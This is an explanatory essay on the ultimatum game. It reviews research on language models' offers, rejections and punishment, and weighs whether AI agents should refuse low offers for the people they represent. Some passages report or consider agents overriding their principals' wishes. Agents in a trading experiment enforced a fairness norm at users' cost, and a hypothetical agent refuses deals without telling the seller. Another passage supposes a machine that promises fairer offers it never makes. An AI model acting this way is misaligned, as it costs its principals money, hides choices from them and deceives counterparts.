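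Drouvelis and colleagues suggest that taking looks worse when giving is possible, so proposers expect harsher retaliation. They didn't measure these expectations directly, and responders' behaviour only partly fits the explanation. When the researchers adjusted for how much the proposer had taken, free retaliation was about equally severe whether or not he could have given. If proposers in the third version expected mild treatment, they were wrong. On average, these proposers ended up with less than the 1,000 yen they had started with, so many would have done better to take nothing. Each person played only once, so they had no chance to learn this.

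Free retaliation is also hard to classify as revenge or fairness. A responder who destroys all of the proposer's own money leaves him with only what he took from her. If he took half of her money, both end up with 500 yen. Much of what looks like fury could be an attempt to make the outcome equal, although the study's separate measure of how much people dislike inequality didn't predict who retaliated against the proposer.

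### From what people do to what they should do

Experiments can help a responder predict what will happen if she refuses $2. If proposers can see that she is bound to reject anything below a minimum, they will probably offer her more. If she is dealing with a stranger who can't see her policy and won't meet her again, she will probably just lose the $2. Whether she ought to refuse also depends on her values, since she could accept both predictions and still think that either refusing or accepting is beneath her.

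A successful demand isn't necessarily fair, either. In the experiment with messages, responders used threats to get between 55% and 75% of the money, and nothing distinguishes their success from that of someone defending an even split. Common opinion is a better guide to what people will tolerate than to what they are owed. Players in some cities regularly punished those who contributed most, and buying the role of proposer at auction didn't give a player a moral right to two thirds of the sum.

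Even when punishment works, it can leave the two players with less money between them, as it did in the power-to-take game. Responders in the version with both added features ended up about 170 yen richer than those in the basic version, though this gain is uncertain because each version had only about 40 pairs. Proposers ended up about 500 yen poorer, so each pair lost more than 300 yen overall. Someone who thinks that people should keep what they earn may accept this loss, but someone who wants the two players to have as much as possible between them will prefer the basic version, in which most victims did nothing.

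## How language models respond to low offers

When a language model refuses an offer of $2 out of $10, its refusal is harder to interpret than a person's. The model's training text includes decades of writing about the ultimatum game, so it may refuse because people in published experiments refuse, regardless of what it stands to gain or lose. An agent that follows a policy should change its answer when the payoffs change and keep it when only the wording changes. Many of the models researchers have tested fail at least one of these requirements.

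### Twelve models and a reward for rejecting

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on an ultimatum game with 100 points to divide. Each model first played against a copy of itself, but most never made the offers that would have drawn informative responses. Bin Tareaf therefore presented every model with the same nine offers: 10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50 points. The models responded under the usual rules and again in a version where the responder got 40 points for rejecting.

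In the new version, a responder that maximises its points should reject every offer below 40. One that has only memorised how people behave should still reject offers below about a third of the total and accept the rest, including 33 and 37. The table shows how the change affected each model's threshold, which is the highest offer it rejected.

| Response when rejecting paid 40 | Models |
|---|---|
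| Rejected offers up to 37 and accepted 40 or more | R1-Distill |
| Threshold rose | Qwen3-14B (from 25 to 33), Qwen2.5-7B (from 33 to 40) |
| Threshold fell | Qwen2.5-14B (from 33 to 10), Mistral (from 50 to 45) |
| Threshold appeared for the first time, at 30 | Qwen3-32B |
| No clear threshold | Qwen3-8B, Phi-3, Llama-3.1 |
| Threshold stayed the same | The remaining three |

Only R1-Distill put its threshold where the payoffs required. It was also the only model in the group with reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem in writing before it answers. It rejected offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games. (Bin Tareaf says Qwen2.5-7B fell short, which seems harsh, because a responder that rejects an offer of exactly 40 gets 40 anyway.)

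Qwen3-32B is the clearest case of a memorised result. It had no threshold under the usual rules. When rejecting an offer earned it 40 points, it rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, giving up 7 and 3 points. It had apparently recognised that it should reject low offers, but used the human threshold instead of working out its own. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer under both sets of rules, even 10 points when it could have had 40. Qwen1.5 and Gemma-2 rejected nearly every offer under the usual rules, when rejecting earned them nothing.

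An average rejection rate would hide these differences. The next table compares three imaginary models that respond to the same nine offers.

| Imaginary model | Rejects under the usual rules | Average rejection rate | Rejects when rejecting pays 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs the payoffs | Offers up to 30 | 44% | Offers up to 37 |
| Repeats the human result | Offers up to 30 | 44% | Offers up to 30 |
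| Ignores the offer | 44% of offers of any size | 44% | 44% of offers of any size |

The 44% rejection rate alone doesn't show that all three models have a human-like dislike of unfairness. Breaking the results down by offer identifies the model that ignores the offer, since it rejects 50 as often as 10. The researcher has to change the payoffs to tell the other two apart. Asking a model whether it recognises the game doesn't help. Bin Tareaf asked this separately and found that recognition didn't predict behaviour.

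This is good evidence about twelve small models, all of which fit on one consumer graphics card, but weak evidence about reasoning training, because only R1-Distill had it. R1-Distill is a small model trained to imitate a larger one, and it completed only part of Bin Tareaf's wider set of experiments. The test also measures something narrower than willingness to punish, since a responder who turns down 37 points to get 40 is choosing the larger payoff. R1-Distill's results show that it can follow the payoffs, but not that it would give up points to defend a fair share.

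### What models offer and what they would accept

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) tested six models in both roles, with sums of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. Each model played either for itself or for a human, against either a human or another AI. Araujo and Uhlig ran each combination 50 times, each time in a new conversation. As responders, the models stated the lowest share they would accept.

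| Model | Average offer | Average minimum it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 23% | 12% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill (32B) | 33% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 44% | 10% |
| Mistral (7B) | 62% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 68% | 36% |

Araujo and Uhlig describe three modes of behaviour. In "Spock" mode, a model maximises its payoff, so it offers almost nothing and accepts almost anything. In human mode, it offers something near an even split and rejects low offers. In altruistic mode, it gives away more than half. The same model could switch between modes. Llama 3.3 offered over 90% of $10 when it played for itself against another AI, but far less when it advised a human.

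As responders, most models tended to accept low offers, as a player concerned only with its own payoff would. Mistral was the main exception and required about half the total. The small Llama model also required at least half, except when it played for itself against another AI, when it would accept very little. GPT-5 mini would accept almost any offer at every stake.

Like people, three of the models lowered their minimum share as the sum grew, by 5 to 7 percentage points for each tenfold increase. Llama 3.3 followed a pattern that is hard to justify by either fairness or self-interest. According to Araujo and Uhlig's regression estimates, when it played for itself against another AI, its minimum rose from about 2% of $10 to about half of $10,000. Against a human proposer, its minimum fell from about 7% to roughly zero over the same range.

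The models also generated explanations for their choices. For generous offers, the stated reason was mostly to avoid a rejection, and fairness was usually mentioned as a way to make acceptance more likely. Mistral, for example, advised a human to keep $1 and offer $9 to an AI to be sure of getting something. A proposer who follows this advice gives up nearly as much as a rejection could cost him. Araujo and Uhlig caution that a model's explanation may not describe what produced its offer.

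If the models made generous offers because they feared rejection, they judged the risk badly. On average, every model offered more than it would have demanded as a responder. Llama 3.3 offered other AIs nearly everything, although it would usually have accepted much less. Offering too little could also be a mistake. When GPT-5 mini played for itself against a human, it offered only about 18% of the sum. If humans reject anything below 25%, as Araujo and Uhlig assume, GPT-5 mini would lose about 60% of the payoff available to it.

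The proposers in these experiments had to guess what the responder would accept, so the results don't show whether the same models would change their offers if they could read the responder's policy.

### Punishing someone who was unfair to others

Some experiments give a model the role of an onlooker who can pay to punish someone for treating another person unfairly. In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 with 1,017 people. They created 1,017 versions of each model, giving each version one participant's age, gender and personality scores.

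In each round, one player divided 30 points with another, keeping between 15 and 20. An onlooker had 10 points and could pay between 0 and 9 of them to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. All four models punished more than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people, 35 times for GPT-3.5 and 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. If people punished half the time, these three models would punish 92%, 97% and 98% of the time.

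People punished more as the division became more unequal and less as punishment became more expensive. The models' response was closer to all-or-nothing. They mostly accepted a split of 15 and 15 but almost always punished one of 16 and 14. The graded acceptance rule would punish a 16 and 14 split slightly more than 6% of the time, which is enough to make taking the one extra point unprofitable. It would punish a split of 20 and 10 slightly more than 25% of the time. The models therefore punished small departures from equality far more often than deterrence requires.

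Liu and colleagues also asked people and models to rate how pleasant or unpleasant they felt after seeing each division. They then trained a program to predict each decision and measured how much each factor contributed to the predictions.

| Who decided | Contribution of the pleasantness rating | Contribution of the cost of punishing |
|---|---|---|
| People | 21% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | Less than for people |
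| o3-mini | 43% | Less than for people |

Across the four models, cost contributed between 11% and 28%. GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishment cost more. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were more sensitive to cost than the other two, but less sensitive than people were.

In a second experiment without questions about feelings, people and models both punished less, and the difference was larger in three of the models than in people. Liu and colleagues conclude that models use something like emotion to decide. A simpler explanation is that a question about feelings leads the model to draw on stories in which people get angry and retaliate. The researchers checked that a maths question didn't have the same effect, but they report this only for people. Under either explanation, asking a bargaining agent how it feels about an offer could make it more punitive.

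Reasoning training doesn't have a consistent effect on punishment. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), the reasoning model o1 punished less than GPT-4o in three different games. The difference was clear when the model was an onlooker, but in the ultimatum game it could have been due to chance (p = 0.083). In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, however, DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, had higher odds of punishing than GPT-3.5.

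Some simulated agents also respond to whether others can see them punish. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), punishment fell by 16% when the decision was private. Punishing in public can earn the punisher money in this game, because another player later decides how much to entrust to them. The same reputation effect can make refusing $2 worthwhile for someone who cares only about money.

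Punishment may not affect models the way it affects people. Bin Tareaf also had four copies of a model play a public-goods game in which punishment cost the same as in Fehr and Gächter's experiment. The option to punish had raised contributions among people, but among models it reduced final contributions in four of nine possible comparisons, by up to 53% of each player's starting amount. Contributions fell most among the models that spent the most on punishment. The causation could run either way, since low contributions give players more to punish. But a designer shouldn't assume that punishing another AI agent will make it more cooperative.

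### Setting the threshold from outside

A developer might try to set the right threshold for an agent through its prompt or by changing its activations, which are the numbers a model computes between reading a prompt and producing an answer. Both methods can change how often a model rejects low offers.

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) induced emotions in language models in two ways, either by prompting them to simulate a feeling or by adding a pattern associated with that feeling directly to their activations. The models then accepted or rejected unfair splits of sums between $5 and $15. Sadness and disgust both made Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, reject more offers, as they do in people. Most of the other models also rejected more, but one version of Olmo3-7B did not.

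Tak and colleagues suggest that the result may be so consistent because the ultimatum game and the effects of emotion on it are well represented in the training data. If so, the model is reproducing a second published finding as well as the first. Prompts also tended to have extreme effects. In a separate gambling task, prompting even mild fear stopped the model from gambling almost entirely. Changing the model's activations had smaller, more gradual effects but was less reliable. Tak and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate a model's decisions by inducing emotion, without changing any of the facts.

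Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, tried to set the acceptance threshold itself. They gave Llama 3.3 (70B) offers out of 100 tokens. Without any intervention, it began to accept at about 30. They then compared several ways of moving this threshold:

- **A persona.** When the prompt described the model as altruistic, it accepted offers as low as 10.
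- **Worked examples.** The prompt contained six sample decisions with reasoning. By changing how many of them ended in acceptance, the researchers moved the threshold between roughly 10 and 40.
- **A sparse autoencoder.** This is a second network that breaks activations down into features people can interpret. The researchers found a feature related to altruism and strengthened it.
- **A probe.** This is a simple classifier, which the researchers trained to tell from the activations whether the model would accept. By pushing the activations along the direction it had learned, they could aim for thresholds between 30 and 60, though with diminishing effect at the extremes.

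Changing the activations had a smaller advantage over prompting here than in a gambling task, because worked examples did well here and prompting barely helped there. Fan and colleagues call acceptance "high altruism" when they train the probe, but a completely selfish responder would also accept 10 tokens. The probe measures willingness to accept and can't distinguish generosity towards the proposer from a desire for the money. The control isn't tied to fairness either, because someone who can raise a threshold from 30 to 50 can also raise it to 60, and the agent will then reject an even split.

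A model may not bargain the way it is told to. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) told models to be greedy, fair or selfless. They ran 2,700 games with six models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3. Each pair had up to five rounds to divide $10, and the proposer could make a new offer after each rejection.

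Two fair agents always reached a deal, and two greedy agents did so in 93.7% of games. Yadav and colleagues had expected a greedy proposer to start by claiming at least 70% and a greedy responder to hold out for at least 60%. Those demands are incompatible, so at least one side must have given way in nearly every game. In a correction published in October 2026, the researchers reported that agents almost always chose strategies that matched their instructions, but that greedy and selfless agents still fell short of the expected outcomes. Yadav and colleagues suspect that training models to please people makes the models follow extreme instructions less strictly. A responder told to insist on $5 might also accept less, which would be a serious weakness if proposers found out.

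Models' behavior can depend on details that should be irrelevant, such as the language of the prompt. *The Language of Bargaining* (2026) found that in one version of an ultimatum game between models, the second player's earnings differed between prompts in Gujarati and prompts in English or Hindi. The form of the question may matter too. Llama 3.3 began accepting at about 30% when Fan and colleagues showed it particular offers, but when Araujo and Uhlig asked for the lowest offer it would accept, its answers averaged 10%. Other differences between the two studies may explain some of that gap.

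### How to tell whether a model has a policy

No model in these experiments followed the kind of policy the theories require. R1-Distill comes closest because its threshold matched the payoffs, but a responder that always takes the larger amount would behave the same way when rejecting pays 40. GPT-5 mini is the most consistent across different sums, but it accepts almost any offer. The punitive models have a clear rule against unequal splits, but they apply it with little regard for how unequal the split is or how much punishment costs.

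The results also come from small or older models. GPT-5 mini, one of the newest, is a smaller version of a model that OpenAI has since surpassed, and GPT-3.5 predates reasoning models. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable and may easily calculate the right response, so they may not share these faults. A stronger model got a better price in Anthropic's marketplace trial, but haggling is a different skill from knowing when to reject a final offer.

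Several papers, including *BehaviorBench* (2026) and *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), ask a model for the lowest offer it would accept. This is a reasonable way to look for a policy of flat refusal, because the model has to answer before it sees an offer. But a single minimum can't reveal the graded rule, under which a responder who thinks $5 is fair accepts $2 slightly less than 63% of the time. A better test would start by measuring how often the model accepts each offer.

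Measuring such probabilities takes many trials. With 20 games at one offer, an observed rate of 63% has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 50% or 80%. Cutting the margin to 5 points takes about 360 games. Twenty games are enough to find a sharp threshold, but not to tell whether a model refuses just often enough to make low offers unprofitable.

The researcher would then change one thing at a time and compare the results with what the graded rule predicts.

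| Change to a $2 offer out of $10 | What a responder following the graded rule should do |
|---|---|
| Translate the prompt, reword it or ask how the model feels | Keep accepting just under 63% of the time |
| Let the proposer keep $2 after a refusal, with $5 still his fair payoff | Accept just under 50% of the time |
| Have a random draw set the offer, with no proposer choosing it | Always accept |
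| Have the proposer announce that he has already committed to the offer | Keep accepting just under 63% of the time |
| Offer the responder $4 elsewhere | Refuse and take the $4 |

The 50% figure would be especially informative because a model is unlikely to have memorised it. The random draw would help to show whether a responder refuses low offers as a deterrent or because it dislikes unequal outcomes. There is nobody to deter when chance sets the offer, so a responder who still refuses must have some other reason.

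The researcher would also need to test the proposer, because models don't always respond to incentives as theory predicts. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran an auction in which bidders do best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to them. One model did so in all 30 trials, while another did so in only 3.3%, though its bids were usually close. In the ultimatum game, a researcher could show the responder's acceptance rates to some proposers and hide them from others. If both groups made the same offers, the responder would be losing money by refusing and getting nothing in return.

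A developer could use a model that fails this test by having an ordinary program calculate the acceptance probability and draw a random number. The language model would only read the offer and write the reply. Proposers could inspect the program, and changes in the prompt's tone wouldn't affect the calculation. The model would still have to judge what each side stands to gain and whether an offer is really final, and someone would have to tell the program what share is fair.

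## Refusing on behalf of someone else

When an AI agent turns down $2, it gives up its principal's money, whereas a person would be giving up her own. Suppose the used-car seller, who values his car at $5,000, has an agent handle the sale. The buyer offers $5,600, which would give the seller $600 of the $3,000 in gains. If the agent follows the graded acceptance rule and regards an even split as fair, it refuses this offer slightly more than three times in eight. When it refuses, the seller misses out on the $600 gain and his car remains unsold.

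Unlike the punishers in most experiments, the seller's agent neither suffers from an unfair offer nor pays to refuse it. A responder does both. An onlooker, the role in which Liu and colleagues tested language models, isn't harmed by the offer but gives up her own points to punish it.

Some of the usual reasons for refusing also disappear. People may refuse because they enjoy rejecting a mean offer or because accepting it would hurt their pride, but a seller who never hears about the $5,600 gets no satisfaction from the refusal. The main reason left is that refusing might lead to better offers later, and those may go to somebody else.

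When an agent refuses an offer for a seller's car, the seller may well never hear about it. He sees the price if the agent accepts a bad offer, but if it refuses one, he sees only an unsold car, which could just as easily mean that nobody wanted the car. Unless the agent reports its refusals, he can correct it for accepting too easily but not for refusing too often.

He may also have a different idea of what is fair. Perhaps he needs cash this week and would gladly take $5,600, or he spent months on repairs and thinks anything under $7,000 is an insult.

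### Instructions, norms and asking first

The simplest rule is for the agent to do what the seller tells it. The money is his, and he knows things the agent may not, such as when his rent is due. An instruction can also work as a commitment. If the agent has orders to refuse anything under $6,500 and nobody can reach the seller, the buyer can't pressure anyone into accepting less.

But the seller could also order the agent to refuse anything under $7,700, which would give him nine tenths of the gains. An obedient agent would be helping a greedy responder. An instruction also won't change the buyer's offer if the buyer doesn't know about it. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, let some participants personalise the version of ChatGPT that would play for them by answering seven questions, such as whether they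 preferred fairness or efficiency. Other players knew about the personalisation but couldn't see anyone's answers, and they treated personalised agents much like standard ones.

Alternatively, the agent could apply a standard that most people share, whatever its principal thinks. Buyers could then learn one policy instead of guessing at thousands of private ones, and a greedy seller couldn't use the agent to hold out for $7,700. Some evidence suggests that people respond well to such agents. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, 1,152 people played social dilemmas, games in which each player is tempted not to cooperate even though everyone does better if all cooperate. People cooperated with fair agents about as often as with other people, but less often with selfish agents or with ones designed to be cooperative. These weren't ultimatum games, so the result is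 only indirect evidence about refusing offers.

The objection to a shared standard is that the seller pays to enforce a norm he may not accept. Some agents in Anthropic's book-trading experiment imposed this kind of cost on their users.

The agent could also ask the seller before refusing. This takes only a message, and it prevents the agent from giving up $600 that the seller badly wanted. But it also weakens the deterrent. A seller offered $5,600 is in the same position as a responder offered $2, and if he cares only about money, he accepts. A buyer who knows that the agent always asks first can offer $5,600 with confidence.

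The agent can avoid this problem by asking the seller to approve the policy before any offer arrives. It could explain that it plans to sometimes refuse low offers, and that if the buyer offers $5,600 anyway, the policy will cost him an average of $225. If he agrees, the agent can refuse without asking again and tell him afterwards. A seller with only one car to sell might reasonably say no.

### Whether people object to a machine that refuses

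In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) studied how people judge models that divide money or refuse offers on someone's behalf. They registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, then ran two experiments with 2,658 people from representative UK and US samples.

The researchers used a method that the economists Krupka and Weber published in 2013. Participants rate each possible action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". They earn a bonus if their rating of a randomly chosen action matches the most common answer, so they have a reason to report what they think most people believe. The researchers then convert the four ratings to −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1.

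In the British experiment, either a person or a model acting for that person divided £10, and the recipient couldn't refuse. Participants considered an even split the most appropriate in both cases. But they rated eight of the eleven possible splits lower when a model made them, including every split that gave the recipient less than half. The rating for giving £4, for example, was 0.21 lower.

The American experiment was about refusals in a $10 ultimatum game. Each participant rated one of three pairings. The table shows approximate average ratings, calculated from Niszczota and Antoniou's regression estimates.

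| Offer refused | Person refuses a person | Model refuses a person | Person refuses a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| $2 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| $6 | −0.47 | −0.42 | −0.35 |
| $8 | −0.56 | −0.54 | −0.41 |

Participants did not rate refusals by a model as significantly less appropriate than refusals by a person, either overall or for any single offer after the researchers corrected for eleven comparisons. They rated the model's refusal of $2 slightly lower, but even at the far end of the margin of error, the difference is 0.17, about a quarter of a step on the four-point scale. Any objection people have to machines enforcing fairness is apparently small.

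Niszczota and Antoniou describe the last column differently in their abstract and discussion. In the abstract, they write that it is more appropriate to reject offers from machines than from people, which is correct for the average across all eleven offers. In the discussion, they report no difference for low offers. The results support this, since the difference was statistically significant only for offers of $6 or more. Even at $8, participants still disapproved of refusing a model's offer, though less than they disapproved of refusing a person's.

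Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people dislike seeing a model give away most of its principal's money. If so, they may also dislike seeing a model lose that money by refusing, but the experiment provides little evidence of this. Participants read that the responder had delegated the decision, so they could take the model's authority to refuse for granted, and none of them stood to lose money from a refusal.

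The ratings also give limited guidance to an agent that wants to follow a shared norm. People agree that an even split is the best offer, but they are less sure about when a responder should refuse. On average, they considered refusing $2 only somewhat appropriate, and their ratings for refusing $4 were close to zero.

### How people treat machines that bargain

Niszczota and Antoniou describe a 2003 study in which Sanfey and colleagues found that people reacted worse to low offers from other people than to low offers from a computer. Sanfey and colleagues argued that a computer's offer is less insulting because a computer has no intentions. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, report that most earlier studies also found people more willing to accept unfair offers from machines than from people.

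More recent results don't fit this pattern. Treiman and colleagues found no clear difference in how people treated offers from an AI and from a person. Dvorak and colleagues found that people demanded an average minimum of 4.17 out of 10 from ChatGPT and 4.12 from a person, a difference too small to matter much in practice. Niszczota and Antoniou also cite a 2025 experiment by Borthakur and colleagues in which people rejected low offers from an AI more often than those from a person.

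The studies may disagree partly because they differ in who gets the machine's money. *Social preferences toward humans and machines* reviews more than 160 studies of cooperation with machines and finds that they handle this very differently. In an experiment with 1,198 people, participants cared considerably more about a machine's payoff when they knew a person would receive it. Refusing an offer from a computer that keeps nothing punishes nobody, whereas refusing one from a buyer's agent costs the buyer money.

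Even so, people will pay to punish a machine. *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm* (Dolan, 2026) describes experiments with more than 6,000 participants, who retaliated against unfair machines as often as against unfair people. Eng and Yam, the psychologists who ran the experiments, report in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm* that punishing a machine gave people less sense of justice than punishing a person in their first main study. Their later studies only partly replicated this.

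Dolan also reports that people felt more strongly that justice had been done if the machine sounded hurt or promised to make fairer offers. A developer could therefore satisfy angry customers by having the machine promise fairer offers, even if it never makes them. A refusal meant to get better offers succeeds only if the machine's next offer is higher.

People also treat someone differently when a machine answers for them. In the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, proposers offered 4.81 out of 10 when a person would respond but only 4.53 when ChatGPT would respond on that person's behalf. They also said they cared less about equality when an AI made the decision. The early version of ChatGPT in the experiment accepted lower offers than people did. In a 2017 study cited by Treiman and colleagues, however, people behaved more fairly towards computer agents acting for others than towards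 those others directly.

When proposers in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment couldn't tell whether a person or ChatGPT would respond, they offered about as much as they offered a person. Participants may have anticipated this, since they delegated 41% of their decisions when they could do so secretly and 38% when they couldn't. A principal may therefore want to hide his agent, but then the agent's policy of refusing low offers can't deter them. Revealing the agent helps him only if the policy gains him more than he loses from proposers offering machines less. Dvorak and colleagues didn't test whether it would, because proposers learned nothing about how ChatGPT would respond.

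### Refusing in order to train a machine

Some people refuse low offers because they want to influence how a machine will treat others. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments in which people changed their decisions when they knew that an AI would learn from them. They did so whether or not they could benefit from the training themselves.

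In the first experiment of their 2023 paper, 213 people each responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10. About half learned that their answers would train an AI they would meet in a later session. These people rejected more offers of $3 or less than the others did, but about as many of $4 or more. In a second experiment, some participants learned that only other people would meet the AI, and they also rejected more unfair offers.

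These refusals cost participants very little. They received 5% of what they had earned in one randomly chosen round, so refusing $2 meant a 1 in 24 chance of losing ten cents, or less than half a cent on average. People might be less public-spirited if they had to give up $600.

It is also unclear whether participants were trying to improve the AI. The researchers didn't ask about motives, and in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool says participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences". When the researchers later told people their answers would no longer train anything, those who had trained an AI before kept rejecting more offers, apparently out of habit.

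A follow-up, *Do people think fast or slow when training AI*, makes it look less likely that people reject unfair offers as a calculated investment. This time, the AI would learn how to respond to offers, and some participants would later make offers to it. These participants still rejected unfair offers, even though accepting everything would have earned them more in the first session and taught the AI to accept their low offers in the second.

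If developers train a bargaining agent on the choices of people who know about the training, the agent may learn to refuse more often than those people normally would. Its principals would then pay for the extra refusals.

### One model in many negotiations

Someone who sells one car has little use for a reputation, but a model that handles a million sales gets one even if nobody planned it, because buyers who have dealt with it before can guess how it will respond next time. In the earlier reputation calculation, the chance of another bargain and the chance that the other side knows about past refusals could both be close to 1. A refusal that loses money in one deal could therefore be profitable across all of them. Whoever trains the model in effect sets a policy for everyone who uses it.

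But in that calculation, the responder who gave up $2 also received the better offers later. When agents for different principals share a model, one principal loses the $2 and others receive the better offers.

Suppose a model responds to offers on behalf of 100 principals, and every proposer would offer $2 out of $10 if the model accepted every offer. Its developer switches it to the graded rule, with $5 as the fair share. Some proposers raise their offers to $5, and the rest still offer $2. The table gives approximate averages.

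| Model's policy | Principals who get $5 | Principals who get $2 | Principals who get nothing | Principals' total | Proposers' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 100 | 0 | $200 | $800 |
| Graded rule, 10 proposers raise their offers | 10 | 56 | 34 | $163 | $500 |
| Graded rule, 30 proposers raise their offers | 30 | 44 | 26 | $238 | $500 |
| Graded rule, 90 proposers raise their offers | 90 | 6 | 4 | $463 | $500 |

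As a group, the principals gain if more than 20 proposers raise their offers. If 30 do, the group gains about $38, but 26 people lose $2 each so that 30 others can gain $3 each. Under the graded rule, proposers lose $300 in total no matter how many change their offers. People who use other agents might also gain if proposers can't tell the agents apart and raise all their offers.

The policy looks worse if people make offers as often as they respond to them. They then lose as proposers what they gain as responders, and the refused deals leave them poorer on average. The argument for refusing across many deals is therefore strongest when the model's users usually receive the low offers, as small suppliers to a large company might.

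Each principal would also prefer the model to refuse low offers on everyone else's behalf and accept them on his. If enough principals can secretly override the policy of refusing, and do, low offers become profitable again. If they can't, the agent will sometimes sacrifice one principal's deal to help the others. A union does something similar when it calls a strike, but its members know about the strike and can often vote on it.

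The model's provider could also copy strike pay. If 30 proposers raised their offers, each principal who got $5 could contribute $1.75 to repay those who got nothing and still be $1.25 better off than before. If only 10 did, the winners would gain $30 in total, less than the others' losses of about $68. A provider that promised compensation would therefore have a reason to check whether the policy was working.

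Treiman and colleagues tested one part of the argument and found that people gave up money to train an AI that only others would meet. But these people gave up their own money, and the results don't show whether proposers would offer more in response to a model's refusals. Dvorak and colleagues found that proposers offered less when they knew a model would respond, but those proposers never saw the model's answers, so they couldn't learn its policy.

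A direct test would have proposers deal repeatedly with one model that represents many people, and compare their offers when the model follows different policies. The researchers would need to report how many of those people ended up with nothing, because a higher average could hide those losses. They could also replace the model partway through, as companies regularly do, to see whether proposers expect the new version to refuse as often as the old one.
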